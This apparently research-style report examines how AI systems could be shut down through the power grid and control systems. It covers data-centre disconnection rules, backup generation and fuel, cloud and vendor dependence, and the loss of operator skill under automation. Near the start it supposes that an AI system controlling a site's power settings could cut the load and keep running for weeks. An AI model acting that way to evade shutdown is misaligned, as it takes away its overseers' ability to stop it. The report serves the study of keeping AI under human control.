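| 20 days | The tanks run dry if staff cut the load to 10 megawatts at the start | Only if more fuel has arrived |

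The last row is the most troubling for anyone relying on the fuel to run out. Training a large model may need the whole site, but running an existing one can take far less of it. A company, or an AI system that controlled the site's power settings, could therefore switch off nine-tenths of the load and keep the rest running for weeks.

Fuel deliveries are a better point of control. At full load this site needs 20 tankers of 30,000 litres every day, and police could stop those at the gate. If a site burns gas from a pipeline, someone would have to close a valve belonging to another company. Engineers could also cut the site's network links while the fuel lasted, which would stop the AI from acting elsewhere but would not stop the computation.

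### What the grid rules require

Transmission operators can already cut customers off in a grid emergency. The emergency-operations standard in NERC (2026) requires their plans to cover, where applicable, manual load shedding by operators. The main newer measures specific to data centres are the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 state law, and two proposals that NERC and PJM submitted to FERC in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

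| | Texas Senate Bill 6 | NERC (August drafts) | PJM (September draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | New transmission-voltage customers for the curtailment procedure; generally 75 MW or more for other duties | 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or above | 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or above |
| Means of disconnection | A curtailment procedure and any equipment it needs | None specified, but sites must follow operators' instructions | None |
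| Staying connected through disturbances | Left to separate Texas rules | Left to later standards | Required |
| Data and communications | Disclosure of backup generators | Required | Not covered |
| Disconnection path free of AI | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Texas: curtail, or start your generators

The Texas law comes closest to requiring an off switch. Each utility must develop a procedure for curtailing a new customer on the transmission grid during "firm load shed", the controlled blackouts that operators impose when supply falls short. It must also install any necessary equipment before connecting the customer. The duty covers only sites connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities.

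The Act does not specify what the equipment must be. A breaker that the utility can open from its control room would qualify, but apparently so might an arrangement in which the utility telephones the customer, who then turns down its own servers. The utility must also confer with the customer, where feasible, to coordinate the load shedding. This is sensible in a power shortage, but less so if the authorities no longer trust the customer's systems.

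A separate provision, mainly for sites of 75 megawatts or more, covers customers with backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may direct the utility to make such a customer either reduce its consumption or run its generators. Both options relieve the grid equally, but the customer will normally choose the generators, which let an AI system keep running.

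None of this authorises anyone to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, the aim is to protect households from outages by making large users share the cuts. A government with emergency powers under another law could perhaps use the same equipment, but it would also need to know what backup generation each site has. Another part of the Act requires sites to disclose this to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT.

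Texas has also attached conditions to individual projects. In July 2026 it approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site could quickly cut its power use in a grid emergency, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026).

### NERC: data, instructions and a telephone

NERC's proposal would make data-centre companies directly subject to its standards for the first time. Its definition of a "computational load" site expressly includes AI training and deployment. The first draft, in April, would have covered sites of 20 megawatts or more. NERC then raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and kept it there in the October version, which is described in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). Based on figures in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), that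 threshold would cover about 86% of the data-centre demand expected in the United States by the end of 2027, leaving out about 11 gigawatts, which is enough to run a great deal of AI.

None of the three standards, as drafted in August, requires a remotely operated breaker. CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data that planners need to model a site, including what its computers are used for. CLO-003 covers coordinating protective equipment and recording faults. It would require owners to log when their breakers open, which would help investigators afterwards but would not let the utility control the breakers.

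CLO-002 is more relevant here because it would require data centres to follow operating instructions from the grid's control rooms. Each site's operator would need a working voice link with the grid operator, a way to detect when it fails, and initial training in taking spoken instructions from another person. A utility could use the link to tell a site to reduce its load.

It is less clear that a utility could use the CLO-002 duty to tell a data centre to stay shut down. The duty is meant to protect the grid, and a data centre running on its own diesel no longer burdens the grid. NERC also borrowed from existing standards, including IRO-001, whose 2015 text excuses a company from any instruction that it physically cannot carry out or that would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If the final CLO-002 has similar exceptions, a reluctant owner could argue that a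 sudden stop would damage its cooling equipment.

The standards are not yet in force. Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve them in early 2027. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order that set the deadline for the first batch, also requires NERC to submit a plan for the next batch by 1 March 2027. The next batch could still include a disconnection duty, but NERC's working group has given priority to keeping data centres connected.

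### Why grid operators want data centres to stay on

When lightning strikes a line, the voltage nearby dips briefly until protective relays isolate the fault. Many data centres respond by switching to batteries and then to generators. If several switch at once, power stations are suddenly producing gigawatts that nobody is using, and voltage and frequency rise. In an earlier notice, PJM (2026) called the July event the third of its kind in two years. NERC had already issued an alert in May warning that such drops in demand happen in seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association (2026).

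The remedy is a "ride-through" rule, which requires a site to stay connected during brief disturbances. Under PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), a site would have to stay connected for two seconds if the voltage fell to between 80% and 90% of normal, and for a quarter of a second even if it fell below half. Once the voltage recovered, the site would have two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption. PJM wants its rules to begin on 16 January 2027 and would give existing sites at least a year to comply. Texas regulators unanimously adopted their own ride-through rules on 9 July 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

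These ride-through rules conflict with an AI shutdown less directly than they seem to. When a utility deliberately opens a breaker, the voltage drops to zero and stays there, and PJM's draft lets a site disconnect after a quarter of a second of that. Ride-through could even help with a shutdown, because it keeps the site on grid power, which the utility can cut. If the site had already switched to its own generators after a thunderstorm, opening the breaker would not stop it.

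The draft also exempts sites that are taking part in automatic load shedding when the grid's frequency drops. The relays for this typically trip at a fixed frequency limit, so some sites probably already have a form of disconnection that doesn't rely on AI. But a grid operator can't trigger these relays on command, because they respond only to frequency, and the site's generators will start afterwards as usual.

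The conflict is sharper over on-site power, which makes the grid safer in a shortage but makes the utility's breaker less useful for stopping AI. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* reports that, under a separate PJM plan from August, large users may face curtailment when supply is short unless new capacity or a special procurement covers their needs. Like the choice Texas offers, this gives companies a reason to build or contract for generation, some of which will be beside the data centre.

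Cutting many sites at once would also endanger the grid. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational load, roughly 2.6 times what it lost in July. At a hypothetical pace of 500 megawatts every ten minutes, to give power stations time to adjust, its operators would need a little over three hours to shed this load. PJM forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. Shedding 40 gigawatts at the same pace would take about 13 hours, though operators could shorten this by cutting larger blocks.

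### AI inside the disconnection path

No rule considered here requires any part of this path to be free of AI. NERC's drafts mention AI only as one use of a data centre. A utility and a data centre could both comply even if the utility used a learned model to choose which site to disconnect and the data centre used another to decide which servers to turn off and when to start the generators.

The closest thing to an exception is CLO-002's training in spoken, person-to-person instructions. The training assumes a person at each end of the call, so an AI voice agent answering for the data centre would fit poorly. But after the call, the person at the site may be able to act only through the building's power-management software.

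AI companies are automating their own shutdown procedures with AI monitors, Axios reported in September 2026. Officials would normally ask the company to stop its model in software before cutting the power, because that spares the building's other users. The software stop may fail if the monitor misses the problem or if the shutdown order also covers the monitor. Cutting the power is then the backup, and it is a poor one if it also depends on AI. Axios also reported that powerful systems run across many machines and can't be shut off at a single point, so the power might have to be cut at several sites on the same day.

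A dependable shutoff would need a control at the site that stops the generators from starting and disconnects the batteries, wired directly to the equipment so that no software can override it. Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button for use in a fire, which typically cuts the battery supply along with the mains, but it doesn't shut down other rooms. The grid rules don't require a control for the whole site, or a test of one while the generators are trying to start, and they don't specify who could order its use. The kill-switch bill introduced in Congress in July would place its duties on the AI company, which may be just a tenant in the building.

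Data-centre owners would have good reasons to object. They spend heavily to ensure that no single fault can cut power to a whole site, and this control would add a single point of failure that a saboteur or a careless contractor could trigger. Two locked switches in different rooms would reduce that risk, as would separate controls for the halls that run AI. Separate controls matter most where a building also houses hospital records, emergency-call systems or the software a utility uses to run its own network.

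## Do cloud-hosted and vendor-run control systems leave operators an independent path?

Cloud-hosted and vendor-run control systems often leave operators only a partial independent path. A solar farm or substation usually keeps running on its own controllers when its link to an outside provider fails, but its operators may have no other way to direct it. Relying on outside hosting also complicates cutting power to a data centre. If a utility's control software runs there, the utility could lose the software it needs to manage the rest of its grid.

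Cloud-hosted control software runs on computers owned by a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, and operators use it over a network. Even if the software contains no AI, it may stop working when someone shuts down the data centre it runs in to stop an AI system.

### How operators lose independence without deciding to

Control systems most often move to the cloud through an ordinary software purchase, when a company's servers wear out and the replacement product is available only as a cloud subscription. Tom Alrich, the blogger who opposes letting AI agents run the grid, quotes an employee of a major software company in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* as saying that developers can no longer make money on software delivered only on the customer's premises. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, reports that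 some smaller companies already run their power plants from cloud-hosted control centres. Folkerth is on the NERC team drafting rules for the cloud, but gives personal views.

If the link to such a control centre fails, the protective relays and plant controllers still work because they are on site. Alrich expects most substation and power-plant systems to stay on site, since sending their signals elsewhere would take too long, but says wind and solar farms are likely exceptions. The company does lose the ability to give new instructions from one place. A solar farm can safely follow its last instruction for hours. But a battery holding 200 megawatt-hours and set to deliver 50 megawatts will keep doing so until it is empty four hours later, even if a nearby line becomes overloaded, unless its local controller has a rule for losing contact.

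Vendors also keep remote access to equipment they have sold so they can diagnose faults and install updates. Cutting this connection usually leaves the machine running, but staff may then be unable to make repairs that need the vendor's password or diagnostic tool. Leaving it open is more dangerous, because the vendor, or an intruder using the vendor's account, may be able to stop the machine.

CISA and its partners warn in joint guidance that a device with built-in AI may need the internet to work. If the connection fails, a pump controller might return to fixed settings, continue with a copy of the model stored on site, or stop, depending on its design. The stored copy would keep the water flowing during an internet outage but would not help if operators were ordered to switch off all AI.

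Several owners may hire the same company to run their plants remotely. In its 2025 audits, FERC found operators with more than 500 small generating sites and over 1,700 megavolt-amperes of combined capacity, about as much as a large power station. If the operator's control centre fails, each site can keep running on its local controls, but its owner may have no control room or operating staff to take over. If each site visit took two hours, ten crews would need 100 hours to visit all 500.

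### A broken link and a blocked inverter

A cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines, made by the German company Enercon, had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts. They kept generating automatically, but restoring the links took weeks. The incident is good evidence that local controls can keep a turbine running without a remote link. It provides little evidence about what would happen in an emergency if the grid operator needed thousands of turbines to reduce their output at once.

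Solar inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, and their screens displayed a message that they were not allowed in the country where they were installed. Reuters later reported that the inverters had been disabled from China and that the incident had led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, another supplier, but it could not establish how many units were affected. The equipment was undamaged, but its owners had no way to run the inverters without the manufacturer's permission.

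Governments have mostly responded by restricting access by suppliers from particular countries. In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law banning remote control of solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts by suppliers from countries it regards as a threat to national security, in practice mainly China. The law applied to new installations from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply. It leaves out most household systems, which are small individually but could disturb the grid if one manufacturer switched off thousands of them together.

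The United States has taken a similar approach. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*, an order signed on 26 August declared a national emergency over foreign-produced grid equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, and also covers software and vendors' remote access.

These measures reduce the risk of sabotage by a hostile state, but an owner who replaces a Chinese vendor with a European or American one can be just as dependent as before. In June 2026, Anthropic, an American company, withdrew two AI models because its own government ordered it to. To preserve an independent path, a law would have to require that the equipment can run without its vendor, whatever the vendor's nationality.

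### Why the present grid rules keep most control systems out of the cloud

The CIP standards neither ban nor mention the cloud. NERC based them on a voluntary standard from 2003. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that they rest on the assumption that a utility owns and controls the hardware its critical systems run on. Their basic unit is a "programmable electronic device", which a utility can find, list and protect.

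Cloud software runs on many machines, often in several data centres, and moves between them. Alrich argues that a utility using a cloud service to monitor access to its more important systems would probably need evidence for every machine that had run the service during a three-year audit period. More than 50 requirements apply to such monitoring, so 1,000 machines would mean at least 50,000 pieces of evidence, which no provider would agree to supply. FERC staff similarly found it unlikely that a utility could currently prove compliance, because the provider controls most or all of the hardware, software and data.

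As a result, utilities mostly keep high- and medium-impact systems on their own premises, where staff can disconnect outside links and still have the computers. This protection is accidental, and the CIP standards don't require those computers to work after the disconnection. Low-impact systems are subject to far fewer requirements and can use the cloud. But if a growing company's cloud-hosted control centre passes 1,500 megawatts of generation, its rating rises to medium and the company can no longer prove that it complies. Folkerth writes that some companies are now crossing that threshold.

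The protection can also weaken security monitoring. Alrich recounts that in about 2017 an auditor made a large utility replace a cloud-based security monitor with a less capable on-premises product, a change the auditor believed left the control centres less well protected. The problem may soon grow, because from 1 October 2028 control centres must comply with a new standard on monitoring their internal networks, and many products for this monitoring run only in the cloud.

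### What federal auditors found

The 2025 audits found two companies that had moved access controls to the cloud without a documented agreement on who was responsible for what. One used a cloud service to run the locks and alarms protecting its equipment. The other used a cloud service for the second identity check when staff logged in remotely to devices inside the security perimeter. Some vendors had advertised their services as CIP-compliant when those services met only some of the standards.

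Cloud-hosted login and door-access services don't operate breakers, but an outage of either could stop someone from reaching one. During a cloud outage, the engineer may be unable to log in, and a technician sent to the site may find that the door depends on the same internet connection. The technician can then get in only if the lock stores its own list of authorised people or someone has a metal key.

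FERC also found that companies did not always check their contractors' work. One contractor left unnecessary openings in a firewall, and a vendor did not carry out the two-yearly test of a cloud-based door system. Another company outsourced most of its compliance programme and did not check whether the contractor was doing the work. Poor contractor oversight can also disrupt operations. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson titled "Loss of Telecommunications due to Lack of Contractor Oversight".

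The 2026 audits covered control of the plants themselves, including the shared control centres whose owners had each wrongly rated themselves low-impact. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found two such arrangements, in which a parent company not registered with NERC or a shared contractor ran the control centre. Under NERC's rules, a registered company remains solely responsible for tasks it delegates, so an owner can face a penalty for failures in a control room it does not run.

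Correcting the ratings would bring stronger security to the shared control centre, including staff vetting and records of software changes. But it would not give any owner a second way to operate its plant, so four owners sharing a well-protected control centre could still all lose control at the same time.

The industry has been more concerned about the cloud than about shared control. In the 2025 survey that Buchanan presented, respondents ranked a compromised cloud eighth of 21 risks and unregistered third-party operators last. NERC now seems to disagree with the low ranking of third-party operators. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's 2027 oversight plan lists concentrated control and cloud security among its security priorities. Regional auditors will still decide which priorities to examine at each company.

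### NERC's plan to let the cloud in

NERC began Project 2023-09 to write rules that would let utilities use cloud services for any system covered by the CIP standards. The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, but it would have had to change too many of them, so it decided to write a parallel set. In this "100-series", CIP-102 corresponds to CIP-002, CIP-103 to CIP-003, and so on.

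For each system on its own premises, a utility could choose to keep the old standards, but any system with a cloud component would have to follow the new ones. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a white paper from a training company, explains that the drafts use a "cyber service or system" as the basic unit instead of the device, but keep the 15-minute test from CIP-002.

The new rules would state what a utility has to achieve and let it choose the method. For example, a rule could require the utility to authorise, control and monitor access without specifying a firewall. The utility would set out its method in a system security plan, including which tasks belong to the cloud provider, and a senior manager or delegate would approve the plan at least every 15 months.

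The project is behind its original schedule. NERC raised its priority in January 2026, and the team then planned to request a first ballot in September. Instead, it published four draft standards for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August. Alrich reports in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the team no longer expects voting to start before early 2027. The goal is still to finish by the end of 2027, according to Morgan Lewis, but utilities would not have to comply until FERC had approved the standards and companies had been given time to prepare. Alrich doubts that the rules will be in force before 2030. The last comparable overhaul went to its first ballot in early 2012 and took effect in 2016. At the same pace, a ballot in early 2027 would lead to enforceable rules in about 2031.

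### The argument over the new series

Supporters argue that utilities need the cloud because their suppliers are moving there, and that it can improve security and recovery. A small power company may have only one server room, which a flood could destroy, while a large provider can keep copies of the software in several cities. The drafting team's first white paper drew 45 sets of comments representing about 85 companies, most of which liked the plan.

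Running several copies of a control system in the cloud protects well against floods, but not against a closed account, a faulty update sent to every copy or an order to shut the provider down. Even a regional fault can spread widely, as on 20 October 2025, when a failure in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region disrupted services around the world for much of the day. For a utility, the relevant comparison is between the cloud alone and the cloud with an on-site backup that can take over.

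Most of the doubts concern the drafting. Alrich points out that the team has not defined "cyber service" or "system", the two terms on which the new basic unit depends. A modern program can contain hundreds of components, and one auditor might treat them as a single system while another demanded separate records for each. In an earlier post, Alrich worried even more that hurried drafting would produce standards that do little good. Some commenters want field trials before final approval, and many worry about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely. Morgan Lewis adds that a utility may depend on its provider for evidence that the utility has met an objective.

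Alrich, who does not oppose the cloud, would have preferred a few new definitions and one new requirement in CIP-002, with a voluntary framework for cloud-specific risks. He counted 17 or 18 such risks and estimated that drafting mandatory rules for all of them, at about six months each, would take the team nine years.

The more serious gap for emergency control is that none of the objectives HSI describes is for a utility to be able to operate its equipment after losing the provider. By its account, the four drafts cover how to rate, govern, protect and buy systems, and a later standard will deal with recovery. The team still has time to add this objective, which would fit well in an outcome-based standard. The standard could require a utility to keep a plant controllable for, say, 72 hours without any outside computer and let engineers decide how.

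### Terms that preserve a local path

Until a regulator requires an independent path, a utility has to secure one when it buys the equipment. The periods in the table are examples, not industry norms.

| Term | What the utility would ask for | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation without the vendor | A controller, screen and settings on site that work for at least 30 days without outside contact, including any licence check | The local controller may contain its own AI, and it receives no security updates while disconnected |
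| Features the operator can disable | A switch on site for each AI feature, which a vendor's update cannot reverse | Nothing may be ready to do the work the feature did |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning, a version number for the model, and the right to refuse the change or return to the old version | Notice does not reveal how the new model will behave, and the vendor may delete an old version that runs only on its servers |
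| Tested disconnection | A yearly test in which staff unplug every outside link while the plant is running | The result holds only until the next change to the equipment |

Local operation matters most, because the other terms are of limited use without it. A utility that can refuse a new model but cannot run its plant without the vendor's servers has little choice if the vendor insists. Notice is still useful, because a vendor can otherwise change a model without triggering the utility's change process.

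Morgan Lewis also suggests contract terms on audit rights, activity logs, subcontractors and support after an incident. These would have helped the two companies that FERC found without a documented agreement. The Energy Department's cloud security guidance, published on 1 December 2026, may help utilities write such terms, though Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* describes the guidance as entirely voluntary.

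A contract is weaker protection than equipment. A vendor may break its promises if it goes bankrupt or its government orders it to stop, and compensation a year later doesn't help an operator who needs to open a breaker immediately. If the utility has to choose, it should negotiate for a controller that physically works on its own before a long list of contractual rights.

Disconnection tests also have to last long enough to reveal a dependence on the vendor. Suppose a controller must confirm its licence with the vendor every seven days and stops if it can't. A one-day test that starts at a random time has a one-in-seven chance of including that check, so the controller would usually pass and then fail during a longer outage. A test of just over seven days would catch the problem, unless the vendor had built in a grace period, which the utility should ask about beforehand.

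Owners that share a remote operator should run at least one of these tests together. An owner testing alone can borrow the operator's staff and call its control centre for help, but if the control centre fails, all the owners will need the same few technicians at once.

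## Is a manual override worth anything once operators can no longer run the system unaided?

A utility can own a controller that works without its vendor but have nobody on shift who can run the plant with it. In that case, the value of a manual override depends on what happens after someone uses it. If the override starts a safe automatic stop, the operator only has to recognise when to use it. If the service has to continue, the operator also needs either the skill to run the plant or conventional controllers that can do most of that work.

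### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft long before operators began adding machine learning to them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they can work out how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
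2. People are poor at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
3. The operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so the job then demands more skill than usual.
4. Skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions. Someone out of practice may make it swing around the target, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.
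5. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.
6. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Alarms can automate much of the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then ask a person to judge those decisions. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient, but a large neural network doesn't meet that condition.

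The loss of skill may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, since people who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skills to take over from it.

### Three ways an override fails

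An operator may not notice that the AI needs overriding. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, a controller can hold the pressure steady by speeding up the pumps, and the operator may see nothing unusual until the pumps reach their limit. People also tend to miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite findings that experts show this bias too and that training and instructions did not prevent it. The awareness of over-reliance that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for may therefore not be enough.

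An operator may also see the problem and not dare to act. Switching off the AI has immediate consequences, such as lost production, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, and an operator who guesses wrong will have to explain the decision. The evidence on this is thin. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge also argued that skill lets operators know they can take over. If so, operators who lose their skills may also become less willing to use the override. Written permission to switch off the AI would reduce their fear of blame, but not their doubts about whether they can run the plant.

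Finally, an operator may use the override and then be unable to run the system. Most of the research concerns this problem.

### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator study of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers removed different parts of the automation. Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with all the main aids off.

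The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, seven of the 16 misidentified the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one completed the exercise without any of the navigation errors the study describes.

The researchers had also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter in front of them gave false readings, five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the false readings away from their assigned altitude. Those 12 disregarded the flight director, an automatic steering aid, which shows that people can also override automation when they shouldn't.

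The study found that the pilots' unpractised skills were poor, but it cannot show how far those skills had declined because it did not test the same pilots before they began relying on automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that actively following the automation preserves skill, but with only 16 pilots the evidence is suggestive at best.

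Larger studies also suggest that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did, and long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Gillen tested 30 airline pilots for *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) and found that their basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

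The consequences can be fatal, and *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example. The automatic system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. The accident report listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause.

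### Two studies of endoscopists disagree

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they used AI on some days and not on others, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

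The study compared two periods and was not randomised. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes in the mix of patients could still explain the result. Advanced adenomas matter most, and their number per patient hardly changed.

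A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the improvement did not clearly last.

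The trial does not rule out a smaller loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, and the Polish data are consistent with a fall of only 1.6 percentage points. A modest decline would fit both studies, although they counted different things. The evidence is too weak to assume that a few months of using AI will ruin an expert's skills.

### What carries over to control rooms

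None of these studies tested people running a plant or a grid. The cockpit studies probably apply best to diagnosing faults, because control-room operators also have to work out what has gone wrong from several instruments. Endoscopists repeat one visual task thousands of times, which is more like spotting a faint warning sign in equipment data than managing a blackout.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested how well 204 students took over from automation in a simulation of air traffic control. For half of the students, the automation resolved possible collisions by itself, much as closed-loop AI would. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft that might collide, and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 possible collisions. The students who had only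 the highlighting resolved the missed ones faster.

The students used the automation for only an hour and a half, so the difference probably came from losing track of the traffic rather than losing skill. The same could happen to an expert grid operator on the first day with a new AI system. The experiment is a reason to prefer advisory AI where people must be able to take over quickly, though students are a poor substitute for professional operators.

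Recent research with grid operators has concentrated on how to design AI assistance. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) studies such tools at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from TenneT and its French counterpart RTE, describes grid engineers who still work out solutions manually, check them in simulations and have few decision-support tools. Many grid operators therefore probably still have the skills that AI might erode. Companies could measure those skills before they introduce the AI, which would give them the baseline that the pilot studies lacked.

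Measuring operators' unaided skill early matters because it can decline even under sensible management. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors without an automated checker. With the weakest checker in the model, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the best checker, it detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because the organisation has stopped routine practice. These figures illustrate the incentive and don't measure any real company, but they show why a good record with AI running is no evidence of how staff would cope without it.

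### A race against an overheating line

Whether operators can take over in time depends on the emergency as well as on their skill. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment someone can start an action and still have it work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes.

In this invented example, a storm disconnects a transmission line and its current shifts to a second line, which begins to overheat. A relay will disconnect the second line after 20 minutes. The operators can relieve it by changing the output of two power stations, which takes eight minutes, so they have to decide within

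20 − 8 = 12 minutes.

The AI that normally recommends a remedy has stopped giving sensible advice.

| Step | Practised operators | The same team after years of relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the advice is wrong | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Work out what is overloaded and why | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Choose a remedy and check it | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
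| Compared with the 12-minute limit | 4 minutes to spare | 6 minutes too late |

Both teams have a working override, but the second loses the line and may overload others.

The company could recover the lost time without retraining anyone. If it had a contract allowing it to disconnect a large factory within one minute, the operators could decide as late as minute 19, and even the slower team would just meet that deadline. This would make up for the operators' lost skill by interrupting the factory.

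AI could also shorten the deadline by routinely running lines closer to their limits. The relay might then act after 15 minutes, leaving operators only seven minutes to decide, and the practised team would be a minute late. Practised operators would also be late if they had not been following the grid and needed a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

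### Functions that never had a manual mode

The fastest functions are too fast for any operator, however well trained. When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker typically disconnect it in about a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice as long just to react to a light. Operators never did this job by hand, so there is no manual skill to preserve.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to a learned model in a protective relay, where a manual override would be useless. Switching off the model would be safe only if a conventional relay took its place or the line shut down first.

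### What operators have to practise today

North American grid operators in the main control rooms must pass an exam to earn a NERC certificate and maintain it through continuing training. NERC's training standard requires their employers to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and verify at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. Companies that control the most critical parts of the grid must train operators for emergencies with a simulator or similar technology.

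If a company changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform the new version. A company that introduces AI to recommend remedies for overloads could therefore test operators on using the recommendations and never again test them on finding a remedy themselves.

The EU's guideline on grid operation requires operators to train on the job and in a simulated control room, and has each transmission company certify its own operators. None of the rules on training, certification or restoration drills requires a test with the AI off.

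Nuclear and aviation regulators are stricter about recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But an operator could spend all seven shifts supervising an AI, so to protect against dependence on AI, the rules would have to count hours worked without it.

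Encouragement alone achieved little in aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual skills and had limited means of finding out how often they flew manually. A control room could easily record how often operators work without the AI, since its software can log when the AI was off and who was on duty.

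### Practice that would keep an override useful

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The closest equivalent is an AI-off drill, in which staff run the real system themselves with the AI on standby. The drill also has to remove the AI's advice. Casner and colleagues concluded that flying by hand while following an automatic steering aid probably does not keep a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp. Likewise, an operator who operates the switches the AI recommends is not practising diagnosis.

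Drills also need variety. In the 747 study, pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. An announced drill can't test whether operators notice that the AI has gone wrong. To test that, a trainer could make the AI give plausible but bad advice in a simulator.

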